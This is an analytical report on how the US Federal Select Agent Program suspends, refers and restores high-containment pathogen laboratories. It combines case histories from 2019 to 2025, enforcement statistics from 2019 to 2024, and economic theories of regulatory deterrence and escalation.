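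Inspectors found in 2019 that the new system did not meet standards. According to Fox News, an institute spokeswoman said that staff had also failed to follow local procedures and that workers in the containment laboratories had not had periodic training to renew their certification. The CDC declined to give its reasons publicly, citing national security. It had found faulty record-keeping at the institute in 2015, during the inquiries that followed the Dugway shipments.

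The CDC suspended the registration on 18 July 2019. The institute said it would reopen when the Army and the CDC were satisfied that it could "safely and consistently meet all standards". Consistency is difficult to prove in a laboratory that is doing no work, so the CDC lifted the suspension gradually. From November 2019 the institute could do limited work with select agents, but Army leaders and the CDC had to review and approve each set of studies. After another site visit, the CDC restored the full registration in a letter of 27 March 2020, just over eight months after the suspension began. These dates come from a U.S. Army statement (2020).

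The same statement claimed that there was never a risk to employees, the public or the environment, and that nobody had detected infectious agents outside the containment areas. ABC7 later obtained CDC documents listing the violations, some of which inspectors had called serious. If the Army was right, the case does not fit easily with the programme's published test for a full suspension, which is imminent danger. The CDC has not said whether it saw a danger that the Army did not, or used its broader power to suspend any laboratory that breaks the rules.

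No civil penalty is on record here either, and nobody seems to have published how much the order cost or how much research was lost. The order never affected the institute's work on the new coronavirus, because the virus was not a select agent. In early 2020, its scientists could therefore study the virus causing the pandemic while the CDC still limited their work with select agents. This was fortunate for research on treatments, but it also meant that an order based on faults in general biosafety did not cover all the work those faults could affect.

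### The 2021 letter: three promises and a suspension

The suspension letter of 11 March 2021 shows more clearly than any of the four cases above how an authority loses patience with remediation. Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, obtained the letter under the Freedom of Information Act, with many details blacked out.

The laboratory had reported discrepancies in its inventory of select agents in January 2019, October and November 2020, and January 2021. After each incident, its responsible official assured the Federal Select Agent Program in writing that staff had received new training in keeping the inventory. The records still did not correctly show how many vials the laboratory stored, how many it had moved between inventories and what had finally happened to them. In the letter, the programme concluded that the failure was systemic and suspended the whole registration.

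It cited no infection, release or theft in the legible parts, and its stated legal ground was that the laboratory did not meet the requirements of the regulations. An unreliable inventory can still be dangerous, because the laboratory may not notice when somebody steals a vial. But the January discrepancy alone was probably not why the laboratory lost its permission to work, since it had kept that permission after two earlier ones. By 2021 the official's promises were no longer good evidence that anything would change.

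To have its registration restored, the laboratory had to provide documents showing that it had:

1. counted every vial of every select agent
2. updated its inventory procedures to comply with the rules
3. improved its quarterly checks, so that the vials in each container matched the records
4. trained all approved staff in the new procedures
5. given the responsible official a greater part in verifying the inventory.

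The order still allowed the laboratory to count its vials of select agents, but not to do any other work with them. The laboratory had a week to confirm that all other work had stopped, and until 11 August, five months after the order, to complete the corrections. If it missed that date, it could lose its registration permanently and would then have to destroy its agents or transfer them to a registered laboratory. The programme reserved the right to check the corrections on site, a sensible precaution given that the previous assurances had all been on paper. The first condition is easy to verify, but the laboratory and the programme could disagree about what counts as "greater" involvement by one official.

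The letter also cites the appeal rules of both departments and requires all activities with select agents to remain halted during an appeal. The HHS regulations leave that requirement uncertain. The Federal Select Agent Program gave the same instruction to the laboratory it suspended on 19 February 2021, but told it to appeal to the Secretary of Agriculture, whereas the March letter names the Administrator of APHIS for appeals on the agricultural side.

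It is not known whether either laboratory reopened. The March letter mentions possible revocation but not a fine, so it does not show whether the programme also referred the case.

### The NIH facility in 2025: when the owner orders the stop

Fort Detrick also houses the Integrated Research Facility, which belongs to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the research arm of HHS. It is one of the few places in the world that can scan infected animals with medical imaging equipment under maximum containment. On 29 April 2025 HHS halted research at the facility after what an official described as repeated safety incidents, according to *HHS halts work at high-risk infectious disease lab following repeated safety violations* (Schemmel, 2025).

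The halt followed an incident on 10 March, after which one person lost their job. Legal Insurrection's *HHS Officially Suspends Research at NIH High-Security Pathogen Lab* (2025) reprints an HHS spokesman's statement that the pause would last until the department could "correct the safety culture", and the department's promise that work would continue once the staff were safe. The freezers were padlocked. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the HHS Secretary, told a Senate committee in May that the FBI was investigating.

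HHS acted as the laboratory's owner, even though the CDC, which shares responsibility for the licence, belongs to the same department. An owner can halt any work, on listed pathogens or not, without citing a regulation or naming a condition for reopening. That makes an owner's order broader and quicker than a suspension, but its purpose can be harder to judge. Gizmodo noted that Kennedy had promised before taking office to try to shut down infectious disease research at the NIH, so an outsider cannot easily tell how much of the halt was about safety and how much was about policy.

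"Safety culture" was also a poor public test for restoring work, because nobody outside the department could check when the facility had met it. In June 2025 Maryland's members of Congress asked for the reasons for the halt, the timetable and the status of the FBI investigation, according to Baltimore Fishbowl (2025). When three of them wrote again on 18 March 2026, they understood that HHS had lifted the halt, but they still had to ask when it had done so, what the FBI had found, how far work had resumed, and what had happened to the 168 people who had worked at the facility (Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen, 2026). NIH had meanwhile moved the facility to a different research division. The halt appears to have stopped work at the laboratory for months, and restarting idle equipment costs extra.

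The outcome is therefore only partly known. The facility had probably reopened in some form by March 2026, with a different place in the organisation and possibly different priorities, so the reopening is hard to count simply as a restoration.

### What the stoppages have in common

In most of these cases, someone other than the programme's inspectors found the problem. An activist group exposed Texas A&M, a customer noticed Dugway's live spores, and the leak at Tulane was discovered when monkeys fell ill. The laboratory in the March 2021 letter reported its own discrepancies. Inspectors found the problem first only at Fort Detrick and at the laboratory suspended that February. According to the Army's investigators, inspections can miss problems because laboratories prepare extensively for announced visits and tend to cut back their work with select agents, while inspectors look at written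 procedures and the state of the building. At Dugway, inspectors did not examine how the laboratory actually produced its material.

The programme therefore depends heavily on laboratories to report their own failures, and suspensions can make them reluctant to do so. GAO noted that fear of bad publicity, or of losing permission to do research, might discourage reports of accidents. Texas A&M kept working for a year without reporting the infection. It probably suffered more than it would have by reporting at once, but only because an outsider found the documents.

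Where the terms are known, laboratories could resume work only once they had corrected faults to the authority's satisfaction, never simply after a fixed period. This is right for a safety measure, since waiting does not make a dangerous laboratory safe. But it prevents a laboratory from planning its reopening, as Texas A&M found when it was still closed after the date it had expected to reopen.

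Only Texas A&M is known to have paid a penalty. The programme now refers every full suspension to outside investigators, so the other suspensions may have led to cases that closed without publicity or ended in settlements that do not name the laboratory. Even less is known about the harm done by stopping research. There are counts of projects and grants, but apparently no estimate of how much a suspension delayed vaccines or treatments, and without one it is hard to say whether any of these stoppages was too long.

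These famous cases are also not a representative sample. People heard about these laboratories because they handled anthrax or Ebola, belonged to the Army or had a determined critic, and the two letters of 2021 became public only because somebody asked for them. A suspension at an obscure laboratory that fixed its faults in six weeks would probably leave no public record. The table below is therefore a better guide to what a suspension can involve than to what usually happens.

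| Laboratory | Trigger | Scope | Duration | Restoration test | Referral and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas A&M, 2007 | Unreported infection and exposures, which an activist group uncovered | *Brucella* and aerosol work, then all select agents | Full stop from 30 June 2007, still in force in February 2008 | Every issue addressed, then a return inspection | Inspector general; $1 million settlement |
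| Tulane, 2015 | Infected monkeys outside the laboratory | All select agents | About 14 or 26 months, depending on the source | Inquiry complete and problems corrected | None known |
| Dugway, 2015 | Contamination, three months after a customer found live anthrax | Anthrax, then all select agents three days later | From 28 August 2015; end unclear | CDC's terms unclear; the Army Secretary's approval for activities under his own ban | Army inquiry named twelve people; no civil penalty known |
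| Army institute, Fort Detrick, 2019 | Wastewater treatment, training and procedures | All select agents | Just over eight months, with limited work after about four | Army and CDC satisfied that it met all standards consistently | None known |
| Unnamed laboratory, March 2021 | Repeated inventory failures after written assurances | All select agents, except to count vials | Five months to correct the faults; outcome unknown | Five documented corrections, with a possible site visit | None known; threat of revocation |
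| NIH facility, Fort Detrick, 2025 | Safety incidents, according to its owner | Research at the facility | From 29 April 2025; apparently lifted by March 2026 | Corrected "safety culture" | FBI investigation; findings not public |

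## How often is each measure used, and does the mix keep laboratories safe?

The Federal Select Agent Program rarely stops all work at a laboratory. From 2019 to 2024 it carried out 1,134 inspections and imposed three new full suspensions. All three are probably public knowledge. One was at the Army institute at Fort Detrick in 2019, and the other two match the unnamed laboratories that received suspension letters in February and March 2021.

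The Federal Select Agent Program reported no suspended registrations in 2022, so the suspensions of the two unnamed laboratories had apparently ended by the end of 2021, less than a year after they began. That doesn't prove that both laboratories reopened, because a suspension also ends when a laboratory gives up or loses its registration.

### The counts from 2019 to 2024

The figures below come from the programme's annual reports and their published summaries. The suspended registrations column includes suspensions in force at any time during the year, so the same laboratory can appear in two consecutive years. Civil referrals are those to the HHS inspector general or the APHIS investigators. A dash means the year's summary has no figure.

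| Year | Registered laboratories | Inspections | New corrective action plans | Suspended registrations | New full suspensions | Revocations | Civil referrals | FBI notifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 247 | 189 | 1 | 3 | 1 | – | 1 | 18 |
| 2020 | 244 | 149 | 3 | 1 | 0 | – | 1 | 18 |
| 2021 | 233 | 206 | 0 | 2 | 2 | – | 0 | 22 |
| 2022 | 234 | 197 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 24 |
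| 2023 | 226 | 197 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 2024 | 230 | 196 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| Total | | 1,134 | 5 | | 3 | | 4 | 112 |
| Per 100 inspections | | | 0.4 | | 0.3 | | 0.4 | 9.9 |

Adding up the number of registered laboratories in each year gives 1,414 "laboratory-years". On average, a laboratory had about a one in 470 chance of a new full suspension in a given year and about a one in 350 chance of a civil referral. The chances were presumably much higher for a badly run laboratory.

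Corrective action plans are surprisingly rare, given that they are supposed to be the programme's main formal tool for fixing compliance problems. In 2015 an internal CDC review reported that negotiated plans resolved most of these problems, but five new plans in six years are too few to resolve most of them now. Either the programme now uses formal plans much less, or the reviewers also counted the ordinary corrections that every laboratory has to make after an inspection.

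Even the figure of five depends on which of two official documents you use. The Federal Select Agent Program's web page lists three new plans for 2021, while its printable summary lists none. Three cannot be right, because only three laboratories had plans that year and one of those plans had started in 2020.

During the pandemic, many of the inspections behind these rates were at least partly remote. The Federal Select Agent Program conducted 103 of its 149 inspections remotely in 2020, and only 19 of its 206 inspections entirely on site in 2021. An official on a video call can read training records but would struggle to notice air flowing the wrong way. Some faults from those years may therefore have gone unrecorded, although 2021 also had the most new suspensions.

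Civil referrals used to be more common. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FSAP Infographic 2017* (2018) lists seven referrals to the HHS inspector general in a year with 169 inspections, or 4.1 per 100 inspections. The average rate from 2019 to 2024 was less than a tenth of that. Seven is the most in any year since 2015, so part of the fall may reflect an unusual year, but no year from 2019 on had more than one referral. It's unclear whether laboratories improved or officials became less willing to refer them.

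The number of registered laboratories also fell, from 291 in 2015 to 230 in 2024. The Federal Select Agent Program reports that 105 laboratories withdrew over those ten years. Those that left in 2023 and 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. That is plausible, since keeping a registration takes a lot of work, but a laboratory that expected trouble at its next inspection might give the same reason.

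The programme turns away people much more often than it stops laboratories. From 2019 to 2024, between 12 and 27 people a year failed the FBI background check. Eighteen failed in 2024, seven because they were in the United States unlawfully and six because of a serious conviction. Four of the 18 appealed, and none succeeded. In 2023, three people appealed and one succeeded.

### Do the counts include partial stops?

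The Federal Select Agent Program's suspension counts for 2019 and 2020 included partial suspensions. The program described the three suspensions in 2019 as partial or full, and the only one in 2020 was a partial suspension left over from an earlier year. That may well have been the suspension of the Army institute at Fort Detrick, which did not regain its full registration until March 2020. The reports for 2023 and 2024 also count partial suspensions, and they list none of either kind for those years.

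Yet the programme found urgent problems in both those years. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Erratum*, which corrects its 2023 figures, lists six "immediate action observations" (findings that call for immediate action) at three laboratories that year. The programme issued ten to four laboratories in 2024, and two to two laboratories in 2025.

Seven laboratories received urgent findings in 2023 and 2024, but the programme reported no suspensions, even though an immediate action can include a partial suspension. Perhaps all seven only had to change a practice. Or perhaps some had to stop work, but the programme does not count closing a room as suspending a registration. The published figures fit both explanations, so nobody outside the programme can tell how often it uses partial suspension, its most precise tool.

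The two agencies also issue immediate action observations at different rates. In 2024 and 2025 together, the APHIS division issued six in 70 inspection reports and the CDC division issued six in 291, so the APHIS rate was about four times as high. This could be chance, because a single bad laboratory can receive several observations. It could also mean that the agencies use different thresholds, which would matter to a laboratory that can choose between them because it holds agents on both lists.

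The fall from ten observations to two in 2025 is not good evidence of improvement. The number of laboratories involved fell only from four to two, and the lapse in government funding limited the programme's work that autumn. The full annual report for 2025 would help, but the CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* did not yet list it in mid-2026. Recent annual reports have appeared between September and November of the following year.

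### What did the referrals lead to?

Notifications to the FBI are the largest number in the table, but most of them have little to do with punishment. Of the 14 notifications in 2024, nine concerned losses. One laboratory found its missing material, and the other eight cases resulted from record-keeping errors, such as staff using up or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. Two concerned agents that were found outside registered space or were not listed in the inventory. The other three involved a trespasser who never reached the registered area, a former employee linked to a loss, and a suspicious email.

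The FBI seems to consider few of these cases for criminal investigation. It considered none of the 24 notifications from 2022. It decided that 17 of the 18 from 2020 needed no action, and one was still pending when the Federal Select Agent Program published its figures. The exception is 2023, when the programme reported that the FBI considered seven of 16. The programme did not say which seven, or whether any led to charges. The mix of cases that year looked much like that of other years, except that five of the 16 involved agents in the wrong place or missing from the inventory.

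Civil referrals are more serious, but the annual reports do not give their outcomes. The 2023 referral concerned failures in security, training, records and oversight by the responsible official, and the 2024 referral concerned inventory and records. It is not known whether either led to a penalty, so readers cannot calculate from the reports what share of referrals do.

Public settlements range from about $12,000 to the $1 million that Texas A&M paid, with recent examples of $165,000 and $30,000. Cases also take a long time. The HHS inspector general settled the $30,000 case, with a Wisconsin laboratory, in December 2022. The programme referred nobody in 2021 or 2022, so if the case began with a referral from the programme, it had been open for about two years or more. Even if every referral from 2019 to 2024 had ended in a $165,000 settlement, the cost would have averaged less than $500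 a year per registered laboratory.

The programme's rule is to refer every full suspension, but its figures for 2021 are hard to reconcile with that. It imposed two full suspensions that year and reported no referrals to the HHS inspector general or APHIS in 2021 or 2022. If the laboratories belonged to another federal department, that department's inspector general could have taken the cases without their appearing in the count. Otherwise, the programme did not follow its rule. Outsiders cannot check because the programme has withheld the names of both laboratories.

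A laboratory can be correcting problems while it is under investigation. Judicial Watch obtained a letter dated 11 March 2020 about a corrective action plan at an unnamed laboratory. APHIS's investigators had written about the same laboratory less than two weeks earlier.

Revocation has been rarer still. In 2023 the programme revoked one commercial laboratory's registration for failing to comply with the regulations, but did not give details of the breach. It reported no suspensions in 2022 or 2023, so it seems to have used its harshest measure without suspending the laboratory first.

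### Two decades without a death

The programme's strongest claim for its system is that, since it began in 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers, no reported illness or death among the general public, and no outbreaks of animal or plant disease.

This is a good record, but its wording does not cover workers who fell ill and recovered, such as the scientist who caught brucellosis at Texas A&M. Another worker became ill in 2020. In 2023 a worker caught tularemia, a bacterial infection, from a cut while examining a dead animal outdoors, but that person's employer was not registered with the programme. The claim about animals also depends on whether the infected monkeys at Tulane count as an outbreak.

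Exposures are much more common than illness. In 2024 registered laboratories reported 83 releases, a term that includes needlesticks and animal bites as well as escapes, and 69 people at 41 laboratories received medical monitoring or treatment. In 2023 there were 87 releases, and 52 people received monitoring or treatment. Nobody at a registered laboratory fell ill in either year. This may be partly due to prompt antibiotics and monitoring, rather than the programme's inspections and sanctions alone.

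The record is also better evidence about ordinary accidents than about a catastrophe. Thousands of people handle these agents every year, so if work in the laboratories often killed people, somebody would probably have died by now. But the record is compatible with a risk of a rare escape starting an epidemic that most people would find unacceptable. If the chance of such an escape were 5 per cent a year, the chance of getting through the 22 years from 2003 to 2024 without one would still be about 32 per cent (0.95^22).

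There is also no comparison group, because every American laboratory that possesses select agents has to register unless an exemption applies. Nobody can observe similar laboratories under a stricter or more lenient regime. There might still have been no deaths if the programme had suspended ten times as many laboratories.

### What the reviewers found

In the summer of 2015, when the Dugway shipments had just come to light, the CDC's director, Tom Frieden, ordered a 90-day review of the agency's half of the programme. The reviewers concluded that its enforcement options were limited and difficult to scale to the range of faults that inspectors found. They also found that:

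- laboratories had reported differences in the skill and approach of inspectors
- between 20 and 30 per cent of final inspection reports missed the 30-day target
- laboratories had no standard method of identifying their riskiest activities
- the word "release" covered both a spill inside a safety cabinet and anthrax spores escaping into the surrounding community.

They recommended grading faults by severity and asking a panel of experts to compare past faults with the action the CDC had taken. They also wanted the CDC to look at how regulators in nuclear research and aviation safety use advice and incentives.

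The programme has since fixed several of these problems. It now grades every departure from the rules by severity. Reports became much more punctual, and from 2022 to 2024 all of them met the 30-business-day target. But the review's complaint about enforcement was partly about the tools available, and grading does not add any. Between requiring a supervised plan and stopping part of the work, the CDC still has few measures of its own that a laboratory would regard as punishment.

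In 2016 GAO examined cases in which laboratories had wrongly believed a pathogen was dead. It found that the programme had been inconsistent in referring such cases to investigators, and recommended clear criteria. The programme's published grounds for referral appear to be a response, though the two suspensions of 2021 leave some doubt about how consistently it applies them.

In 2017 GAO found that the programme was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversees. It also found that inspections might not target the most dangerous activities, because the programme had not formally identified them. HHS and the Department of Agriculture agreed with GAO's recommendations. Around the same time, a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) held a hearing on concerns about federal oversight of these laboratories, which then numbered 276.

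Since then, the programme has published a joint strategic plan, in November 2018, and the CDC has started using a complexity score to decide how often to visit a laboratory. In 2024, 141 of the 196 inspections were mainly "verification" visits, which concentrate on the parts of a registration with the highest risk of compliance problems. However, a mistake might do more harm where compliance problems are less likely, for example in a small team that grows plague bacteria and keeps perfect records.

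The independence problem is harder to solve because it comes from the structure Congress created. The federal government ran 31 of the registered laboratories at the end of 2024. Some, such as the NIH facility at Fort Detrick, belong to the two departments that run the programme. An official who suspends such a laboratory stops the work of colleagues under the same Secretary. The CDC suspended the Army's laboratories in 2015 and 2019, but the Army belongs to a different department.

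### Compliance, weak enforcement or early repair?

The programme takes its small number of compliance problems as evidence that most laboratories obey the rules, which would explain the lack of suspensions. Officials may also avoid suspending laboratories that deserve it. Or inspectors may find faults early and laboratories may correct them before they become dangerous, in which case a successful programme would produce a year without suspensions.

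Compliance is not near-perfect, and the programme finds many more serious departures than it formally sanctions. From 2019 to 2023 it found 164, or about 17 for every 100 inspections. In that time it started four corrective action plans, imposed three full suspensions, made three civil referrals and revoked one registration. Even if each of those eleven steps had dealt with a different departure, more than 150 serious departures would have led to nothing harsher than an immediate action, closer monitoring or an ordinary correction. The number of laboratories involved is smaller, because several departures often come from one inspection.

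It is harder to choose between weak enforcement and early repair, because both would produce the same annual counts. Other measurements could separate them.

| What to measure | If most laboratories comply | If enforcement is weak | If early repair works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious faults on thorough surprise visits | Few | Many, often old | Some, mostly recent |
| The same serious fault at the next inspection | Rare | Common | Rare |
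| Time to correct a serious fault | Short, with few cases | Long, with repeated extensions | Short |
| Who finds the worst problems first | Seldom anyone | Outsiders | Laboratories and inspectors |

The repeat rate would probably be the most useful of these. The annual counts do not include it, but the programme should be able to calculate it from its database, which already tracks each departure until officials close it. The programme would need to follow each laboratory from one inspection to the next and publish the results by type of fault.

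The individual cases are discouraging, and look more like slow escalation than early repair. Inspectors were not the first to find the problems at Texas A&M, Dugway and Tulane, and repeated retraining failed at the laboratory suspended in March 2021. The corrective action plan that ran from 2020 into 2024 may reflect a difficult building project or a laboratory that kept missing its deadlines. But these cases are too few and too unusual to show how most of the 164 serious departures ended.

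The programme may also have few suspensions because it inspects laboratories before registering them. It approved no new registrations in 2023, and one of the seven applications it approved in 2024 had been waiting since 2019. A regulator that keeps weak applicants out will need to suspend fewer licensees later, but safe applicants will also face long delays.

Tips from staff provide little independent evidence of whether laboratories are safe. Both departments' inspectors general run confidential systems for anyone to report safety or security problems, and since 2015 they have received no more than five reports a year. Nearly 9,000 people are approved to handle the agents. The small number of reports could mean that staff have few concerns, raise them internally, don't know the systems exist, or are afraid to use them.

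### Why the public cannot check

The Federal Select Agent Program publishes enforcement totals but usually withholds names. In 2015 the CDC's reviewers noted that generally only the inspected laboratory received its inspection report and corrective action plan. They recommended publishing more combined data, and partly in response the programme released its first annual report in June 2016. Until then, the public had no regular count of its enforcement.

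Some of this secrecy has a good reason. A list of laboratories with unlocked freezers and unreliable inventories would help a thief, and fear of publicity can discourage laboratories from reporting accidents. But many of the larger laboratories are already well known, and once a laboratory corrects a fault, knowing about it no longer helps a thief.

When the programme suspends a laboratory, people who live nearby cannot find out unless the laboratory or a journalist tells them. A foundation may unknowingly keep funding research that has stopped, and other laboratories cannot learn from the mistake. The totals also come out late. The programme suspended two laboratories in February and March 2021, but the count that included them was not published until September 2022.

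Secrecy also prevents the public from checking whether the programme is more lenient with federal laboratories than with private companies, or whether the two agencies respond differently to the same fault. GAO could compare referrals because it had access to the cases.

Anonymous case histories would help with most of this. For each case, the programme could report the type of laboratory, the breach, the measures it took, how long the laboratory took to correct the fault and whether the fault came back. The March 2021 letter is informative even though it is heavily blacked out.

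There are so few cases that some people in the field would recognise a laboratory from such a description. That is a reason to leave out details of its security, or to delay publication until it has corrected the faults. The argument for protecting names is weakest after a revocation, because a laboratory that loses its registration must give up its agents. The company that lost its registration in 2023 gave up its agents, so a thief could no longer steal them there.

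## Why would a regulator prefer repair to a stop, or a stop to repair?

A regulator that lets a laboratory keep working during repairs accepts some danger so that the research can continue. Stopping the work removes most of the danger but halts the research until the repairs are done. The choice also affects how the laboratory behaves, and how other laboratories behave if they hear about it. Most theories of enforcement are about these effects on behaviour, but the trade-off between danger and lost research is simpler and already explains much of why a regulator would prefer one or the other.

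### A month of danger against a month of lost work

Let h be the expected harm from each month of continued work, meaning the chance of an accident in that month multiplied by the damage it would do. Let s be the cost of each month of stoppage, including idle staff and delayed vaccines. The repair takes Tc months if work continues and Ts months if it stops. Assuming the repair itself costs the same either way, stopping is better when

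h × Tc > s × Ts

In an invented example, letting work continue during a repair causes expected harm of $0.5 million a month, and the repair takes six months, so continuing costs $3 million. Stopping the work costs $1 million a month, but staff with no experiments to run finish the repair in three months, so stopping also costs $3 million. With these numbers, the regulator has no reason to prefer either option.

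Now suppose that most of the danger comes from one suite of rooms, and that a three-month partial suspension halts a quarter of the work and removes 80 per cent of the danger. The lost work costs $0.75 million and the remaining danger costs $0.3 million. The total, $1.05 million, is about a third of the cost of either alternative. The last two rows of the table show the results under less favourable assumptions.

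| Option (invented figures, $ million) | Months | Lost work | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working during the repair | 6 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Full suspension | 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Partial suspension | 3 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| Partial suspension, slower repair | 6 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 2.10 |
| Partial suspension, slower repair, hazard spread evenly | 6 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 3.75 |

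A partial stop can greatly reduce risk with little disruption to research when inspectors know where the danger is, but it can be the worst choice when they don't know, as at Tulane.

The result also depends heavily on Ts, the length of the stoppage, which regulators may underestimate. The Army institute at Fort Detrick took just over eight months to regain its full registration. In the example, an eight-month stoppage would cost $8 million, so stopping would make sense only if the danger exceeded about $1.3 million a month.

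The estimate of h is even less certain. Expected harm of $0.5 million a month could mean a 5 per cent chance of a $10 million accident, or a one in 100,000 chance of an epidemic that costs $50 billion. The formula treats these two risks the same, but a regulator probably shouldn't. A regulator would soon learn from experience if the 5 per cent figure were badly wrong, but nobody can check the one in 100,000 figure that way. If the true chance is one in 10,000, the expected harm from six months of continued work is $30 million instead of $3 million. When a mistake could be that expensive and nobody can undo it, a regulator has good reason to stop work even if its best estimate slightly favours continuing.

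Stopping a laboratory can also cause harm. The pathogens stay in the freezers, infected animals still need care, and experienced staff may leave before the work resumes. If these problems added $0.1 million a month to the cost of the full suspension in the example, the suspension would cost $3.3 million and continuing would be the better choice. Researchers might also move the project to a laboratory with worse safety.

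Finally, the sum leaves out the effect on other laboratories. If a suspension led 200 of them to take a little more care, and each avoided $5,000 of expected harm, that would be worth $1 million. This could easily decide a close case, so it matters whether sanctions change behaviour.

### Does a small chance of punishment deter?

Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated offending as something public policy can influence through the probability, size and form of punishment. In the simplest version of his theory, an offender compares the gain from an offence with the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, an article on punishing corporations, gives the example of an offence that would bring in $1 million and carries a 25 per cent chance of getting caught. The penalty must be at least $4 million to cancel the expected gain.

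A government could therefore save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more severely. In a later lecture, Becker noted that this works less well on people who like taking risks, because they respond more to the likelihood of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. The state should also consider how likely it is to punish innocent people.

On this theory, enforcement poses little threat to American laboratories. Civil penalties would average less than $500 a year per laboratory even if every referral led to a typical settlement. Suspension is a bigger threat. About one laboratory in 470 received a new full suspension each year, so if a suspension costs a laboratory $3 million, as in the invented example, the expected cost is about $6,400 a year. That is probably far less than a university pays one biosafety officer, though a badly run laboratory faces a much higher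 risk than average.

Sanctions can also deter organisations that have not received one. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied American water pollution and found that one additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two thirds in the following year, including the effect of the regulator's reputation on other plants. In related work on the years 1990 to 2004, they found that even plants that usually discharged well below the legal limit cut their pollution further when regulators fined other plants. In the 2005 study, an extra inspection did much less than a fine, and non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. This suggests that a warning or a repair plan may do little to deter others. The finding may not apply to suspensions, which are very expensive even without a fine.

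But raising penalties does not always help. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of manufacturers under the same American water law between 1995 and 2001, found that raising either the likelihood or the severity of punishment could backfire where enforcement was weak. Both worked where enforcement was strong, and raising the likelihood worked better.

These results probably transfer poorly to pathogen laboratories. Plant managers can respond to a fine at a neighbouring plant only if they hear about it, and the select agent programme rarely names the laboratories it suspends. A suspension can't deter other laboratories if they never hear about it, though it can still remove a danger.

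### Treating past offenders more strictly

Becker's formula also does not explain why many firms obey rules even where inspections are rare and fines are low. The economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation in 1988, and *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes and tests it.

In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into a lenient group, with few inspections and small fines, and a strict group, with more inspections and larger fines. A firm caught breaking the rules moves to the strict group, and a firm in the strict group that is found to comply has some chance of moving back. Wanting to avoid or leave the strict group gives firms an incentive to comply beyond the fine itself, an effect economists call leverage.

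Cason and Gangadharan's parameters show how strong this can be. In each period, a firm in the lenient group has a 20 per cent chance of being inspected and is fined 50 experimental dollars if it is found breaking the rules. In the strict group, the chance is 50 per cent and the fine is 300. Compliance costs 200. A firm in the strict group that breaks the rules therefore faces an expected fine of 150, which is less than the cost of compliance, so Becker's formula predicts that it will break them.

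But a firm that never complies stays in the strict group and can expect to pay 150 every period. A firm that complies there has a 90 per cent chance of moving back whenever inspectors visit, and it can then break the rules at an expected fine of only 10. If each period counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before it, complying whenever it is in the strict group costs the firm about 877 in the long run, while never complying costs 1,500. If the chance of moving back is only 10 per cent, complying costs about 1,737, so the firm does better by never complying.

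This suggests that a route back to normal treatment can matter as much as the penalty. The laboratory that the programme suspended in March 2021 had five documented conditions to meet and could see what it would gain by meeting them. A laboratory that does not know how to satisfy its regulator, or does not believe it can, has less reason to spend money trying.

Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students at Purdue University, who repeatedly chose whether to comply and were paid according to the results. In the case just described, the model predicts that nobody complies in the lenient group and everybody complies in the strict one, but the students complied 11 per cent and 63 per cent of the time respectively. They broke the rules more often when compliance was expensive and when they had little chance of moving back to the lenient group, but their behaviour changed more gradually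 than the model predicts. Data from real firms also give some support. Inspectors visited American pulp and paper companies more often for three to six months after finding a violation, and inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites deterred later violations, though only slightly.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on Harrington's model. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that its result does not necessarily hold when the regulator does not know each firm's compliance costs. *Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation of the same puzzle: an agency tolerates violations in some matters to get better compliance in others. Either explanation could account for the select agent programme letting a laboratory correct a serious fault without a sanction.

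The model also implies that firms with middling compliance costs break the rules while they are in the lenient group, because they can tolerate being caught once. That may be acceptable for minor pollution, where the regulator wants good average compliance at low cost, but it is much less so if the one violation is a leak of plague bacteria. A pathogen regulator can reasonably visit laboratories with bad records more often, as the CDC does, but a good record should not earn a laboratory very light supervision of its most dangerous experiments.

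### Persuasion with a threat behind it

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue in *Responsive Regulation* that most companies obey the law most of the time because it is the law, that some obey only when it is profitable, and that the same executive can act on either motive at different moments. Companies that care about money will exploit a regulator that only persuades. A regulator that mostly punishes loses the goodwill of people who wanted to comply, and it spends its time in court instead of inspecting.

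Their answer is an "enforcement pyramid". The regulator begins with persuasion and escalates only if the company does not respond. In their example, the next steps are a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of the licence and finally revocation. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator becomes lenient again. They borrow this pattern, called tit for tat, from game theory. John Scholz had applied it to regulation in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* and argued that it works only if companies care enough about future dealings with the regulator to give up a quick gain from cheating.

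The intermediate steps matter because a regulator that can only order a shutdown can rarely do so. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of taking a television station off the air, which would be unacceptable for all but the worst offences, so the station can ignore the threat. Intermediate steps also discourage delay. A company that expects to negotiate will often put off complying even when it would cost little, because delay postpones the expense and may win concessions. It has less to gain if each delay brings a harsher response. A corrective action plan without enforced deadlines would encourage a laboratory to keep negotiating.

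*Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, by Braithwaite, describes a classification of 96 Australian regulators by how they enforced the law. One group, the "Benign Big Guns", had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. It included the central bank, which could take over other banks, and the broadcasting tribunal, which could close a station. Braithwaite suggested that a severe final sanction makes gentle persuasion more effective. The select agent programme fits this description quite well, so its low number of suspensions is not enough to show that it is weak. It doesn't show that the programme is effective either, since Braithwaite warned that his data could not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals.

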